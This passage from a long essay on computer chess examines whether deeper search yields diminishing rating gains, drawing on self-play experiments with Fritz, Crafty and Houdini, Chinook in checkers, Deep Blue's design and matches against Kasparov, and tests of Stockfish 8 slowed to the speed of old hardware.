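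With both corrections, Haworth was more than 99.9% confident that the score falls from the six-ply match through the eight- and ten-ply matches to the twelve-ply one, and likewise from seven to nine to eleven. He was less certain about neighbouring matches, with only 68% confidence that the gain was smaller in the nine-ply match than in the eight-ply one, and the gain rose between the first two matches. Haworth wondered whether a one-ply advantage has to overcome random play at shallow depths before it shows its full value. He also suggested comparing each match with the one two plies earlier, since the evaluation function may favour the side to move, which changes with every ply.

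### What draws do to the curve

The deeper version lost about 11% of its games at every depth, but as depth increased, draws rose from 30.5% to 53.1% and replaced wins. It won about 81% of decisive games in most of the matches up to ten plies, and 75% at twelve.

Draws pull the score towards 50% and the rating gap towards zero. If 30% of its games are draws, a program that wins three of every four decisive games scores 67.5% and is 127 points ahead. Its lead falls to 83 points at 53% draws and to 35 at 80%, although it still wins the same share of decisive games.

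Splitting the Fritz results the same way shows that most of the flattening is due to draws. If the deeper version had kept winning 81% of decisive games while draws rose to 53.1%, its gain would have fallen from 159 points to about 104. The remaining fall, to 84, came from winning a smaller share of the decisive games. Draws probably rose because two copies that both search deeply make fewer tactical mistakes, so more games stay level to the end, but Haworth left open why the losses show no trend.

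Whether this counts as diminishing returns from search depends on the purpose. A forecaster needs the figure with draws included to predict a faster machine's rating, but that figure is less useful for judging whether deeper search still improves the moves.

### Is one ply the right unit?

An objection on the Chessprogramming wiki is that one extra ply makes a five-ply search 20% deeper but an eleven-ply search only 9% deeper. On this view, a match of six plies against five should be compared with one of twelve against ten, and only a smaller gain in the second match would prove diminishing returns. Fritz's gain was not smaller, since its last two steps add up to 92 + 84 = 176 points, slightly more than the 159 points for the step from five plies to six.

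The objection is reasonable when considering search depth alone, but not when considering computing speed. With a branching factor of b, going from ten plies to twelve multiplies the work by b², while going from five to six multiplies it only by b. The gain from a given increase in computing power therefore did shrink.

How far the gain per doubling shrank depends on the branching factor b, which is uncertain for Fritz because Heinz left all its selective methods on. With a branching factor of 3, a doubling is worth 107 points between six and seven plies and 53 between eleven and twelve. With Belle's 5.5, the figures are 69 and 34. The selective methods may also explain part of the decline. A participant in a later discussion among engine programmers asked whether programs showed diminishing returns because they pruned more heavily deep in the tree, or whether programmers pruned more heavily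 because they expected diminishing returns. A twelfth ply that skips most moves adds less strength than a full one, but it also takes less time to search. Heinz wanted further tests with other programs to make sure that his result was not peculiar to Fritz 6.

### Counting how often a deeper search changes the move

Playing thousands of games at twelve plies took months of computing, so several researchers used Newborn's 1985 shortcut of counting how often a program's preferred move changed as it searched deeper.

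The early results suggested that returns did not diminish. In 1997 Newborn and Robert Hyatt tested Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies. From 9 plies to 14, each additional ply changed Crafty's preferred move in 15% to 17% of the positions, and the rate hardly fell. Heinz repeated the test in 1998 with his own program, DarkThought, and later extended it to 16 plies, where the rate was still about 15%.

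With only 347 positions, a measured rate of 16% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is wide enough to hide a slow decline. In 2005 Renze Steenhuisen ran Crafty to 18 plies on 4,500 opening positions and found that the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth. How fast it fell depended on the test set, so it was hard to know which set to trust.

Guid and Bratko (2007) looked for the reason in the positions themselves. They used more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, gives the details: the games came from world championship matches, and the programs searched every position after move 12 at each depth from 2 to 12 plies. Guid sorted the positions by the program's own evaluation at 12 plies. The table shows how often the preferred move changed when the search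 reached the given depth:

| Depth | Crafty, 0 to 1 pawn ahead | Crafty, 2 or more pawns ahead | Rybka, 0 to 1 pawn ahead | Rybka, 2 or more pawns ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 plies | 36.0% | 37.4% | 28.6% | 22.4% |
| 6 plies | 32.3% | 26.6% | 25.4% | 16.4% |
| 9 plies | 27.8% | 22.4% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| 12 plies | 23.2% | 17.9% | 19.0% | 12.2% |

The rate falls in every column, and at 12 plies it is lower in won positions than in level ones. A test set with many lopsided positions will therefore have a lower rate than a set of close ones, which helps explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Guid confirmed Steenhuisen's finding that the rate falls faster late in the game. He used only roughly level positions, so that the many won endgames could not produce the effect.

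Many of the changes are returns to an earlier choice. At 12 plies Crafty changed its move in 23.2% of the nearly level positions, and in a third of those cases it returned to the move it had chosen two plies earlier. Only 32% of the changes were to a move it had not chosen at any shallower depth. Such new choices occurred in about 26% of the positions at four plies and 7.5% at twelve, a much steeper fall than in the count of all changes. The rate of new choices can therefore fall even when the rate of all changes stays flat, as it did in the studies of 1997 and 1998.

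The method also separates programs by quality. Guid ran four programs on the same positions, and the lower-rated programs changed their moves more often. Crafty, the weakest, did so most often, followed by Shredder, an earlier Rybka and Rybka 3. A program with a better evaluation function apparently finds its final choice sooner and has less to gain from further search. These comparisons need some caution because the programs count plies differently. *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?*, a post by Ajedrecista on a forum for chess programmers, cites a warning that Rybka and several others interpret depth in their own way.

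A low rate of change does not prove good play either. Guid's example is a program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order. It never changes its choice with deeper search, and neither would a perfect player. Counting changed moves can show that deeper search alters fewer decisions, but matches are needed to measure the effect in rating points.

### Did errors hide the effect in chess?

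Before Heinz had his results, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta argued in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997) that chess has diminishing returns but self-play matches failed to reveal them. In Othello and checkers, each further ply brought a smaller benefit, while in chess a program that searched one ply deeper kept scoring roughly 80%. They concluded that chess programs make so many errors at depths up to nine plies that the errors hide the diminishing returns. Heinz reports that their explanation also included the abnormal length of self-play games.

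Diminishing returns per move may not show in the results of whole games if the program makes many mistakes and the games are long. Suppose that a program makes a losing mistake on 4% of its moves and that each extra ply halves the rate, to 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%. Each ply then removes half as many mistakes as the one before. But the chance of playing an 80-move game without a losing mistake rises from 4% to 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%, gains of 16, 25, 22 and 15 percentage points. The second and third plies help more than the first, and the gains start to shrink only when mistakes are already rare.

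In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) applied the same measure of the trade-off between search and knowledge to chess, Othello and checkers. They called the reported linear growth of chess strength misleading and attributed it to properties of chess and of chess programs.

Heinz thought the evidence would not survive rigorous statistical testing, and he wanted to see a decline in actual match results. His Fritz experiment then showed one. This result agrees with the Alberta group's conclusion and lends some support to their explanation, since a strong program of 1999 probably made fewer errors at a given depth than The Turk did. It does not test the explanation directly, because Heinz did not count errors. Game length played no part in Fritz's decline, since the games averaged between 63 and 68 moves at every depth.

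The evidence from checkers began with Chinook, the program that Schaeffer's group wrote to challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley defended his title against it in August 1992 with four wins to two. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) argued from that match that beyond some point more search is no longer worthwhile, and that Chinook was close to that point. They described their evidence as anecdotal. The group still moved Chinook to better hardware, which let it search at least two plies deeper than in 1992 (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996, *CHINOOK*).

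Chinook's developers also played self-play matches of 40 games each. Martin Fierz, who wrote his own checkers program, calculated that these were too short to be significant. Fierz (2003) reports in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994* that he then repeated the experiment with much longer matches and found the same decline, this time with statistical significance.

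Fierz doubted that the result carried over to chess. A checkers player must capture whenever possible, so pieces leave the board quickly, and a program soon reaches positions whose result is in its database of solved endings. He estimated that a checkers program can go wrong only in the first 10 to 20 moves. Searching ten plies deeper might halve the number of moves on which it can err. In chess, with perhaps 100 such moves, the same ten plies would reduce them only to 90. He wrote that if this was the only cause of the decline, the decline would not appear in chess.

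Diminishing returns did appear in Fritz 6, which played without endgame databases, so Fierz's mechanism cannot be the only cause. His argument still makes checkers weaker evidence about chess. Othello is weaker evidence too, because a game has at most 60 moves and a deep search soon sees the end. In both games, part of the decline occurs because the search reaches the end of the game. Draws also reduce the gains from deeper search in checkers, where strong players rarely beat each other. In an earlier match between Tinsley and Chinook, 13 of the 14 games were drawn.

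### Houdini and the engine testers

By the 2010s personal computers were fast enough for individuals to run matches of the size that Heinz had asked for. *Diminishing returns in fixed depth testing revisited*, posted under the name Ajedrecista, describes a series of 2,500-game matches in which the program Quazar played against itself searching one ply less. In a study published in 2013, Diogo Ferreira tested the program Houdini at depths of up to 20 plies and estimated the average gain at roughly 66 points per ply.

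Houdini's gain of about 66 points per ply is less than a third of Belle's, but much of the difference arises because Houdini needed less extra computation to search each additional ply. If its branching factor was about 2, as Ed Schröder estimated for his program ProDeo, each additional ply took one doubling of computation, so the gain per doubling was also about 66 points, compared with 84 to 106 for Belle. The gain per doubling seems to have fallen by between 21% and 38%, while the gain per ply fell by about 70%.

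Testers' estimates were similar. In a thread on the programmers' forum some years before 2017, Kai Laskos estimated that doubling thinking time gained about 70 rating points and predicted that the gain would be 50 by 2017. He had bet a bottle of champagne on 45. He had also fitted two curves to results from earlier fixed-depth tests. On one, the gain per ply keeps shrinking towards zero and reaches 30 points at 80 plies. On the other, it levels off at just over 100 points. The first fitted only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.91, so the results at shallow depths were barely enough to distinguish a gain that shrinks towards zero from one that levels off. Hyatt doubted that self-play could settle the question, however many games the testers ran, because a match between two depths of one program might overstate or understate the value of the extra ply.

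In the same thread, Blass and Hyatt disagreed about when searching deeper would stop helping. Blass argued in *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth* that a program could become unbeatable without proving the result of chess, just by finding moves good enough to draw. He suspected that a suitable opening book and about 40 plies in the middle game might be enough. Hyatt replied that the program that searched deeper would keep winning until a program could see to the end of the game, and gave the ending of rook and pawn against rook as an example where search depth decides the result.

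If Blass is right, the deeper program's scoring rate eventually falls to 50% and further speed adds nothing to its rating, whereas Hyatt's view implies that the deeper program keeps some advantage at every depth a computer can reach. Haworth had listed this question as open in 2002. Fritz's results at twelve plies are compatible with both views, since more than half the games were drawn but the deeper version still won three of every four decisive games.

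## Deep Blue and the chess machines before it

The self-play experiments from Belle to Houdini could not measure how much extra speed helps against people. The best evidence comes from a series of special-purpose machines that Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues built from 1985, first as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University and then at IBM. Each machine was faster than the last, and they played in public against strong human players. The series ended in 1997 with Deep Blue.

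### From ChipTest to Deep Thought 2

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalls that Belle made him wonder what would happen if someone made a machine like it a thousand times faster. In June 1985 he concluded that he could fit an improved version of Belle's move generator on a single chip. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that the chip could process up to two million moves per second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips.

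Thomas Anantharaman, another student, connected the chip to a simple chess program he had written, and the program searched 50,000 positions per second. The two decided to enter the 1986 North American championship, which was seven weeks away. To finish in time, Hsu left castling and the rule on repeated positions out of the hardware, and a workstation handled both in the early plies of the search. The machine, called ChipTest, cost no more than about $1,000 in parts. It still had faults when the tournament began, and it scored 50%.

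A year later a revised ChipTest won every game in the championship, including one against Cray Blitz. It searched at least 400,000 positions per second, compared with about 100,000 for Cray Blitz. It also had a better search method, singular extensions, which searches further along a line wherever one side has only a single good reply. Hsu proposed the method after noticing in 1986 that two other programs were playing into long forced lines whose outcome neither could calculate, so that luck decided which one came out ahead.

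Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list the speeds of the later machines:

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | Scored 50% against other programs |
| ChipTest, revised | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 | Won the North American championship |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2 to 6 | 700,000 to 2 million | Beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
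| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14 to 24 | 4 to 7 million | Won the 1991 and 1994 ACM championships |
| Deep Blue, 1996 version | 1996 | 216 | 50 to 100 million | Lost to Kasparov, 2–4 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 version | 1997 | 480 | 100 to 200 million | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |

Deep Thought made the biggest impression on chess players. At Long Beach in 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, and tied for first with grandmaster Anthony Miles. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters. The US Chess Federation rated it 2552, and its results since August 1988, when its speed reached 750,000 positions per second, corresponded to a rating above 2600. In 1989 it won all five of its games at the world computer championship, according to *Deep Thought (Chess)* by the ICGA, which runs the event. That year it also beat David Levy 4–0, the score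 by which Levy had beaten Cray Blitz five years earlier.

In October 1989, Kasparov easily won both games against a six-processor version of Deep Thought that searched more than two million positions per second. In the slides for a later talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu described Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. He wrote that in a serious match, a human grandmaster learns from the computer's mistakes and keeps exploiting them.

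Deep Thought 2 used more copies of the old move-generator chip. Its evaluation hardware was still simple. For instance, it could not recognise positions in which each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours. Such positions are much more likely to end in a draw. The team corrected for this in software, which slowed the machine and caused errors at the boundary between hardware and software. Campbell and colleagues still judged the missing knowledge important enough to accept the loss of speed.

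At the 1995 world computer championship, a 14-processor version searching 3 to 5 million positions per second scored 3.5 out of 5 and did not win the title. It drew with Wchess and lost to Fritz, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. One loss is weak evidence about playing strength, but the result was poor for a machine with so much hardware.

### The forecast of a 3400 rating

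In their 1990 article, Hsu and colleagues announced that IBM's next machine would search more than a billion positions per second. If the observed relation between speed and strength held, they wrote, it would play at a rating of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record. They thought speed alone would let the machine seriously challenge the world champion, and that other planned improvements would let it win, perhaps as early as 1992.

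The forecast follows from two figures in the article, a gain of 200 points per ply and a branching factor of six. A billion positions per second is 1,333 times Deep Thought's 750,000, or 10.4 doublings. With a branching factor of six, this adds 4.0 plies, or about 800 points. The forecast therefore works out to 77 points per doubling, a little below Belle's figures, with no diminishing returns over those four plies.

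Critics attacked the 3400 rating estimate at once. In *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, Alliot (1990) translated a commentary by Pierre Nolot from the magazine's French edition. Nolot pointed out that a 3400 player would win almost every game of a 25-game match against Kasparov, and asked why the team wrote only of a serious challenge. The Elo formula supports his point, since it predicts a score of 97% for a player with a 600-point lead. Hsu replied in the same discussion that the estimate came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English text made the team's reservations fairly obvious.

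Kasparov objected on other grounds. He conceded that a machine searching a billion positions per second might beat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He expected the very best players to prepare for the special weaknesses of machines. After its experiments with Hitech and Lotech, Berliner's group concluded, as quoted by Regan, that deeper search without more knowledge would not lead to world championship level "in any foreseeable time".

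By 1998 Hsu himself had become more cautious. His slides plot ratings against "normalized" search depth. They show Belle at depths of 4 to 8 plies, followed by Hitech, Deep Thought and the Deep Blue prototype (another name for Deep Thought 2), with a target zone for Deep Blue near Kasparov's rating. *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland 1998), a set of notes on the talk, gives the depths as 9 plies for Hitech, 10 for Deep Thought, 11 for the prototype and 13 to beat Kasparov. The slides do not define "normalized", but it must cover more than speed, because Hitech is a ply deeper than Belle although it examined fewer positions per second.

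The plot still gives a sensible target. Searching 13 plies instead of 10, with a branching factor of six, takes 216 times Deep Thought's speed, or about 160 million positions per second, which is within the range Deep Blue reached. Hsu wrote beside the plot that search speed appeared to be necessary, and asked whether it was enough.

### How the 1997 machine chose a move

Deep Blue consisted of 30 connected IBM workstation processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for 480 chips in all. Hsu describes how the machine divided a 12-ply search:

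1. One workstation processor, the master, searched the first four plies in software. This produced about a thousand positions.
2. All 30 processors, including the master, searched those positions four plies further, which multiplied their number by about another thousand.
3. The chess chips searched the last four plies and then carried out the quiescence search.

The software examined less than 1% of all positions but controlled two thirds of the search depth. This let the team put its complicated and frequently changing methods into software, where they took little time, and leave the huge number of positions near the end of each line to the chips. Campbell and colleagues say the software could be changed as needed, while the general form of the search on the chips was fixed.

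The most important software method decided which lines to search further. When a move forced the opponent's reply, the line earned credit, sometimes only a fraction of a ply. Once a side had collected more than two plies of credit, the program searched that line deeper by the excess, rounded up to whole plies. An isolated check therefore did not extend the search, but a long series of threats could extend it a long way. In two positions from the 1997 match, a search with a nominal depth of 12 plies followed some lines for an estimated 29 to 40 plies.

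Each chip was a complete chess machine. For every position it did the following:

- It checked whether the previous move was legal by testing whether it could capture the opponent's king.
- It found the next move to try with an array of 64 circuits like Belle's. The new array could also directly generate checks and escapes from check.
- At the end of a line, it evaluated the position in a fast and a slow part, as Belle had done. The fast part took one clock cycle. The slow part scanned the board one file (column) at a time and assessed king safety, pawn structure, pins, mobility and many other features. It took 11 cycles, but only about 15% of positions needed it.

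The chip took about 10 cycles of 40 to 50 nanoseconds each to process an average position, or 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions per position to do the same work. The chip recognised about 8,000 patterns, and software could change each one's weight between games.

Deep Blue's chips took the same time to evaluate a position however many of the 8,000 patterns had a weight, so once the team had built the chip, it could use more chess knowledge without the usual loss of speed. But it had to choose the patterns before building the chip, because it could not add more afterwards.

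### Peak speed and useful speed

If all 480 chips had worked without pause, Deep Blue would have searched about a billion positions per second, the speed the team had promised in 1990. During the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million in searches longer than a minute, about an eighth of the maximum. It ran at about 100 million in positions with long forced lines and close to 200 million in quiet ones, and its highest sustained speed was 330 million.

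Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among many processors because the result for the first move determines how much of the rest the program can skip. At many points in the tree, Deep Blue had to finish evaluating the first move before it could examine the alternatives in parallel. Its search extensions also made some branches far larger than others, so some processors ran out of work while others were still busy. The team reduced the problem by giving each workstation a spare job and by stopping any chip that had examined more than 8,000 positions so the software could split its task, but the master processor remained the bottleneck.

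Chips can also waste time on positions that a single chip, working through the tree in order, would have skipped. Parallel efficiency, the speed-up over a single chip divided by the number of chips, reflects both losses. Campbell and colleagues measured it on one workstation with 24 chips. Together the chips were 18 times as fast as one chip in quiet positions, an efficiency of 75%, and about 7 times as fast in tactical positions, or 30%. For the full machine they had only indirect evidence, which suggested about 12% in quiet positions and 8% in tactical ones.

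At those efficiencies, Deep Blue's 480 chips did the work of 38 to 58 fully used ones. Going from one chip to 480 is 8.9 doublings in hardware, but Deep Blue's speed rose by only 5.3 to 5.8 doublings. Hsu thought more software work could make the system two to four times faster, but the team chose to spend its time on chess knowledge.

### Twelve plies

Deep Blue's full-width search reached an average of 12.2 plies at three minutes per move. Campbell and colleagues obtained this figure by fitting a line to the time that each successive round of search took in the 1997 match. It agrees with the formula for alpha-beta search, which gives a minimum of 3.7 billion positions for twelve plies and 66 billion for thirteen. At 126 million positions per second, the machine examined about 23 billion in three minutes.

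This matches the 12 or 13 plies that Thompson forecast with a rough calculation. It is less certain that he was right about the reason, because Deep Blue used its speed for more than depth. The team's experiments showed that the selective extensions typically reduced the depth of the full-width search by two plies, so the same machine without them would have reached about 14 plies. The team evidently believed that the machine would play better at 12 plies with extensions than at 14 without them.

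Deep Blue also left out some known ways to search deeper. Its chips had no transposition table, and the team did not use null-move pruning to drop lines early because the initial research had not convinced them it was worth building into hardware. In 2001 the designers wrote that this pruning might have improved the search significantly. Later programs that used it matched Deep Blue on ordinary computers.

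### What the doublings predict

From ChipTest's 50,000 positions per second to Deep Blue's 126 million is a factor of 2,520, or 11.3 doublings. The table shows how many rating points this should have added at three different rates, with two later starting points for comparison:

| Starting point | Positions per second | Doublings to Deep Blue | At 100 points each | At 70 | At 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
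| ChipTest, 1986 | 50,000 | 11.3 | 1,130 | 791 | 565 |
| ChipTest, 1987 | 400,000 | 8.3 | 830 | 581 | 415 |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | 750,000 | 7.4 | 739 | 517 | 370 |

Deep Blue's only rating comes from its six games against Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov was rated about 2815, so Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 gives it a performance rating of about 2875. Hsu warned against taking this number too seriously. Even after a correction for draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2675 to 3125.

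The first version of ChipTest had no rating, but its strength in 1986 can be estimated by working backwards from the table. Its rating would have been about 1745 at 100 points per doubling of speed, 2085 at 70 points, and 2310 at 50 points. A program rated 1745 would be unlikely to score 50%, as ChipTest did, in a championship won by Belle, a master-level machine. A gain of 100 points per doubling is therefore unlikely, while 70 and 50 both remain possible.

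Deep Thought had a rating of about 2600 at full speed. Deep Blue's 2875 was 275 points higher, a gain of 37 points per doubling. However, Deep Thought's rating came from the US Chess Federation and Kasparov's from FIDE. The American scale was probably about 100 points higher, because the 1990 article put Kasparov's record at about 2900. He had only just passed 2800 on the FIDE scale at the time, and his highest FIDE rating ever was 2851. With that correction, Deep Blue gained 375 points, or 51 per doubling.

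Regan estimates ratings from a player's moves rather than from game results. He compares the moves with the choices of Rybka 3, a strong later program, and calculates which rating usually goes with moves of that quality. He obtains 2540 ± 285 for ChipTest's games in a 1989 tournament and 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue in 1997. The gain is 310 points, or 37 per doubling of speed if ChipTest still ran at its 1987 speed. The combined margin of error is about 340 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to 79 points per doubling.

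The cleanest comparison is between Deep Blue and Deep Blue Jr., a version with one workstation and 24 chips. Both used the same chips and therefore the same evaluation function, but the full machine was about five times as fast, or 2.3 doublings. Deep Blue Jr. scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu estimated its rating at over 2700, and a score of 75% against such opponents corresponds to about 2775. By these estimates, the full machine was 100 to 175 points stronger, or 43 to 75 points per doubling of speed. These figures rest on few games, and the grandmasters knew the machine better than Kasparov did.

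All these estimates are lower than Belle's 84 to 106 points per doubling, as diminishing returns would produce. Three of the four also overstate the effect of speed, because the evaluation function improved greatly between ChipTest and Deep Blue. None is precise enough to show how much the gain had shrunk. A 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Regan describes, shows the same tendency. The ratings of chess machines lie close to a straight line up to Deep Thought 2, rated nearly 2700 at 11 plies, but Deep Blue is well below the line, rated no more than 2750 at 13 plies.

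The 3400 forecast was too high partly because Deep Blue ran at an eighth of the planned speed, which by the team's own rule lowered its rating by about 230 points. The corrected forecast is still almost 300 points above Deep Blue's performance rating of 2875. Perhaps 100 of those points come from the difference between the two rating scales. The other 200 may be because each doubling of speed added less than the team had assumed, or because Deep Blue was stronger than its results in six games indicate.

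### Two matches against Kasparov

The 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of its match against Kasparov on 10 February, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion under regular time controls. Kasparov then won three games and drew two, according to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. The score was level after four games, but he found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. This was roughly what he had predicted in 1990. Hsu concluded that "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice."

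For the rematch in May 1997 the team changed almost everything. Case (2003), in *Grand Challenge in Chip Design*, a review of Hsu's book about the project, says that it completely rebuilt the machine:

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second per chip | 1.6 to 2 million | 2 to 2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole machine | 50 to 100 million | 100 to 200 million |
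| Features in the evaluation function | About 6,400 | Over 8,000 |
| Code for the parallel search | | Largely unchanged |
| Result | 2–4 | 3.5–2.5 |

Deep Blue became about twice as fast between the matches. The team judged its search good enough and spent the "vast majority" of that time on the evaluation function. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine every day and took back his moves until he found ones that exposed a weakness. The team then changed the design to fix it.

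Hsu wrote in his 1999 article that the aim was to put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on the chip, and that "speed would be second." An IBM computer with more than 4,000 processors already existed, he added, so anyone willing to pay could build a chess machine over a hundred times faster than Deep Blue. Given Deep Blue's efficiency, such a machine would probably have wasted most of its extra chips, but the team was evidently limited by time rather than by money for hardware. Hsu rejected a faster chip design because it seemed too risky to finish before the match.

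*So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a magazine article published after the match, disputed this account. It noted that calling the machine a number-cruncher would seem to diminish the team's twelve years of work, but argued that the designers had always gone to extraordinary lengths to exploit speed. Hsu would probably have agreed. In his oral history he says that the team cared only about computational speed at first, and realised that it had to add chess knowledge when it tried to beat Kasparov. He also thought that the two reinforce each other, because a deeper search gets more out of the same knowledge.

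One test did compare programs at similar speeds. In early 1997 a hardware fault slowed a single chess chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so that it searched about as many positions per second as the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The chip won all ten games it played against two of the best commercial programs. Hsu concluded with 95% confidence that it was at least 200 points stronger. This roughly fits the rating formula, by which a program 191 points stronger would score 75% and win ten games in a row only about 6% of the time. According to Fotland, Hsu attributed the result to the work on avoiding typical computer weaknesses, and called the evaluation function the key to success.

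This is weaker evidence for knowledge over speed than it looks, because the two sides were equal only in positions per second. The slowed chip still evaluated between 140,000 and 350,000 positions per second, and Hsu estimated that each evaluation did the work of up to 40,000 ordinary instructions. A personal computer running at 180 MHz has only about 500 to 1,300 clock cycles per position at that speed. The chip therefore did far more computing per position, and the programmers of the commercial programs could not have copied its evaluation function without making their programs many times slower. Deep Blue's knowledge thus depended partly on its computing power. Hsu also warned that the score had no bearing on the chip's real playing strength, since the chip won by repeatedly exploiting positional weaknesses in the commercial programs.

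Individual games of the rematch also suggest that chess knowledge mattered. Deep Blue won the second and sixth games. In the second, it lined up its heavy pieces behind a pawn on a file that was still closed and waited, which kept Kasparov on the defensive. Benjamin had explained to the team that being able to open a file later can be worth more than opening it at once, and Hsu had added a feature to the new chip to account for this. Campbell and colleagues call the feature critically important in that game.

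In the sixth game Kasparov let Deep Blue sacrifice a knight for a pawn to attack his king. Other programs of the time tended to win back a pawn at the first opportunity and lose the attack. Deep Blue was two pawns down by the usual count of material, but its evaluation put it about one pawn ahead because it valued the exposed king at about three pawns. Hsu thought that even the 1996 version of Deep Blue would have lost from that position because it gave king safety too little weight. Nobody appears to have tested this with the old chips.

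These accounts come from the people who designed the evaluation function, and they explain two games after the fact. A faster machine with the old evaluation might have won other games. In 2001 the designers wrote that the success was "not the result of any one factor", and called the search capacity, the selective search and the complex evaluation function all critical. Endgame databases, a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games that guided the opening moves, and the tuning of the weights also played a part.

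Kasparov changed between the matches too. In the sixth game in 1997 he chose an opening that Hsu described as a gamble on how computers usually play, and Hsu thought that the long defence in the second game had drained him psychologically. Regan's method rates Kasparov's moves at about 2600 in both matches, some 200 points below his actual rating, with wide margins of error. It rates Deep Blue at 2915 in 1996, when it lost, and 2850 in 1997, when it won, a difference well within the margin of error.

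The results cannot settle the question either. Deep Blue's score rose from 33% in 1996 to 58% in 1997, a swing of 179 rating points. One doubling of speed, worth 50 to 100 points, would explain up to about half of that and leave the rest to better knowledge. But even after the correction for draws, the standard error of the difference between two six-game scores is about 21 percentage points, and the observed difference is only 25, so the swing could easily be chance.

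To separate the effect of speed from that of the evaluation function, IBM would have had to test the old function at the new speed and the new function at the old speed against the same strong opponents. If half the games are drawn, it takes about 200 games per version to distinguish a 50-point rating gain from a 100-point one, and the 1997 Deep Blue played only six.

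## New chess programs on old computers

Deep Blue's speed and its evaluation function improved together. The newer-program test isolates the effect of better programming by keeping the machine the same.

### Hitech at constant speed

Berliner's machine Hitech is an early example. In May 1990 it won the Aegon tournament in the Netherlands, where 14 computers played 14 strong humans. Berliner (1990), in *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, wrote that its American rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 "without any increase in the speed of the Hitech hardware". His group achieved this mainly by teaching it patterns that matter in important chess situations. At Hsu's rate of 200 points for each sixfold increase in speed, or 77 per doubling, the 263-point gain equals 3.4 doublings, or hardware about ten times as fast.

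Hsu replied that 2413 was roughly what he would expect from Hitech's speed alone, and that Deep Thought might also be rated only about 2400 if it ran that slowly. If he was right, Hitech was at first much weaker than its speed allowed, and five years of work brought it up to the normal level for that speed. Berliner answered that by that reasoning home computers, which were ten or more times slower than Hitech, should be rated around 2100, but that they were clearly better.

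Even Hsu, the leading advocate of speed, agreed with him about the home computers. He wrote that their programs had "something extra" that Hitech and Deep Thought lacked, and estimated that the best commercial programs were about 300 points stronger than the academic machines would be at the same speed. At 77 points per doubling, that equals the gain from a machine 15 times as fast. He had only "rough ideas" of how the commercial programmers did it. Neither man's figures come from a controlled test.

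### Slowing down Stockfish 8

Thirty years later, Hippke tested how well a modern program would play at the speed of old computers. He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the free, open-source program, which had no neural network. In his first experiment, in August 2020, he estimated that the program would still be rated about 3000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997 and would fall to Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a home computer processor available in 1994.

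Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeated the experiment and explained each step:

1. He took a starting rating of 3302 from CCRL, a rating list based on games between programs. Stockfish 8 had earned it on an older processor with 15 minutes for 40 moves, or 22.5 seconds per move.
2. Stockfish 8 searched about 777,000 positions per second on that processor, so the rating corresponds to 17.5 million positions per move.
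3. His own computer was ten times as fast and could search that many positions in 2.24 seconds, or about 90 seconds for 40 moves.
4. He played the 90-second version against a copy with 45 seconds. The slower copy was 14 points weaker, which put it at 3288.
5. He halved the time again and again, subtracting the loss each time, until the program searched only 4,300 positions per move.

Kai Laskos ran a similar series with the program Houdini 3 in 2013. The table gives Hippke's ratings and the gain from each doubling for both programs. The Houdini figures are for slightly smaller numbers of positions, from 4,000 to 4.1 million.

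| Positions per move | Stockfish 8's rating | Gain from the last doubling, Stockfish 8 | Gain from the last doubling, Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | | 303 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 335 | 280 |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 201 | 237 |
| 34,100 | 2716 | 277 | 208 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 86 | 179 |
| 136,500 | 2977 | 175 | 156 |
| 273,100 | 3030 | 53 | 136 |
| 546,100 | 3097 | 67 | 134 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 108 | 115 |
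| 2.2 million | 3240 | 35 | 93 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 28 | 79 |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 20 | |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 14 | |

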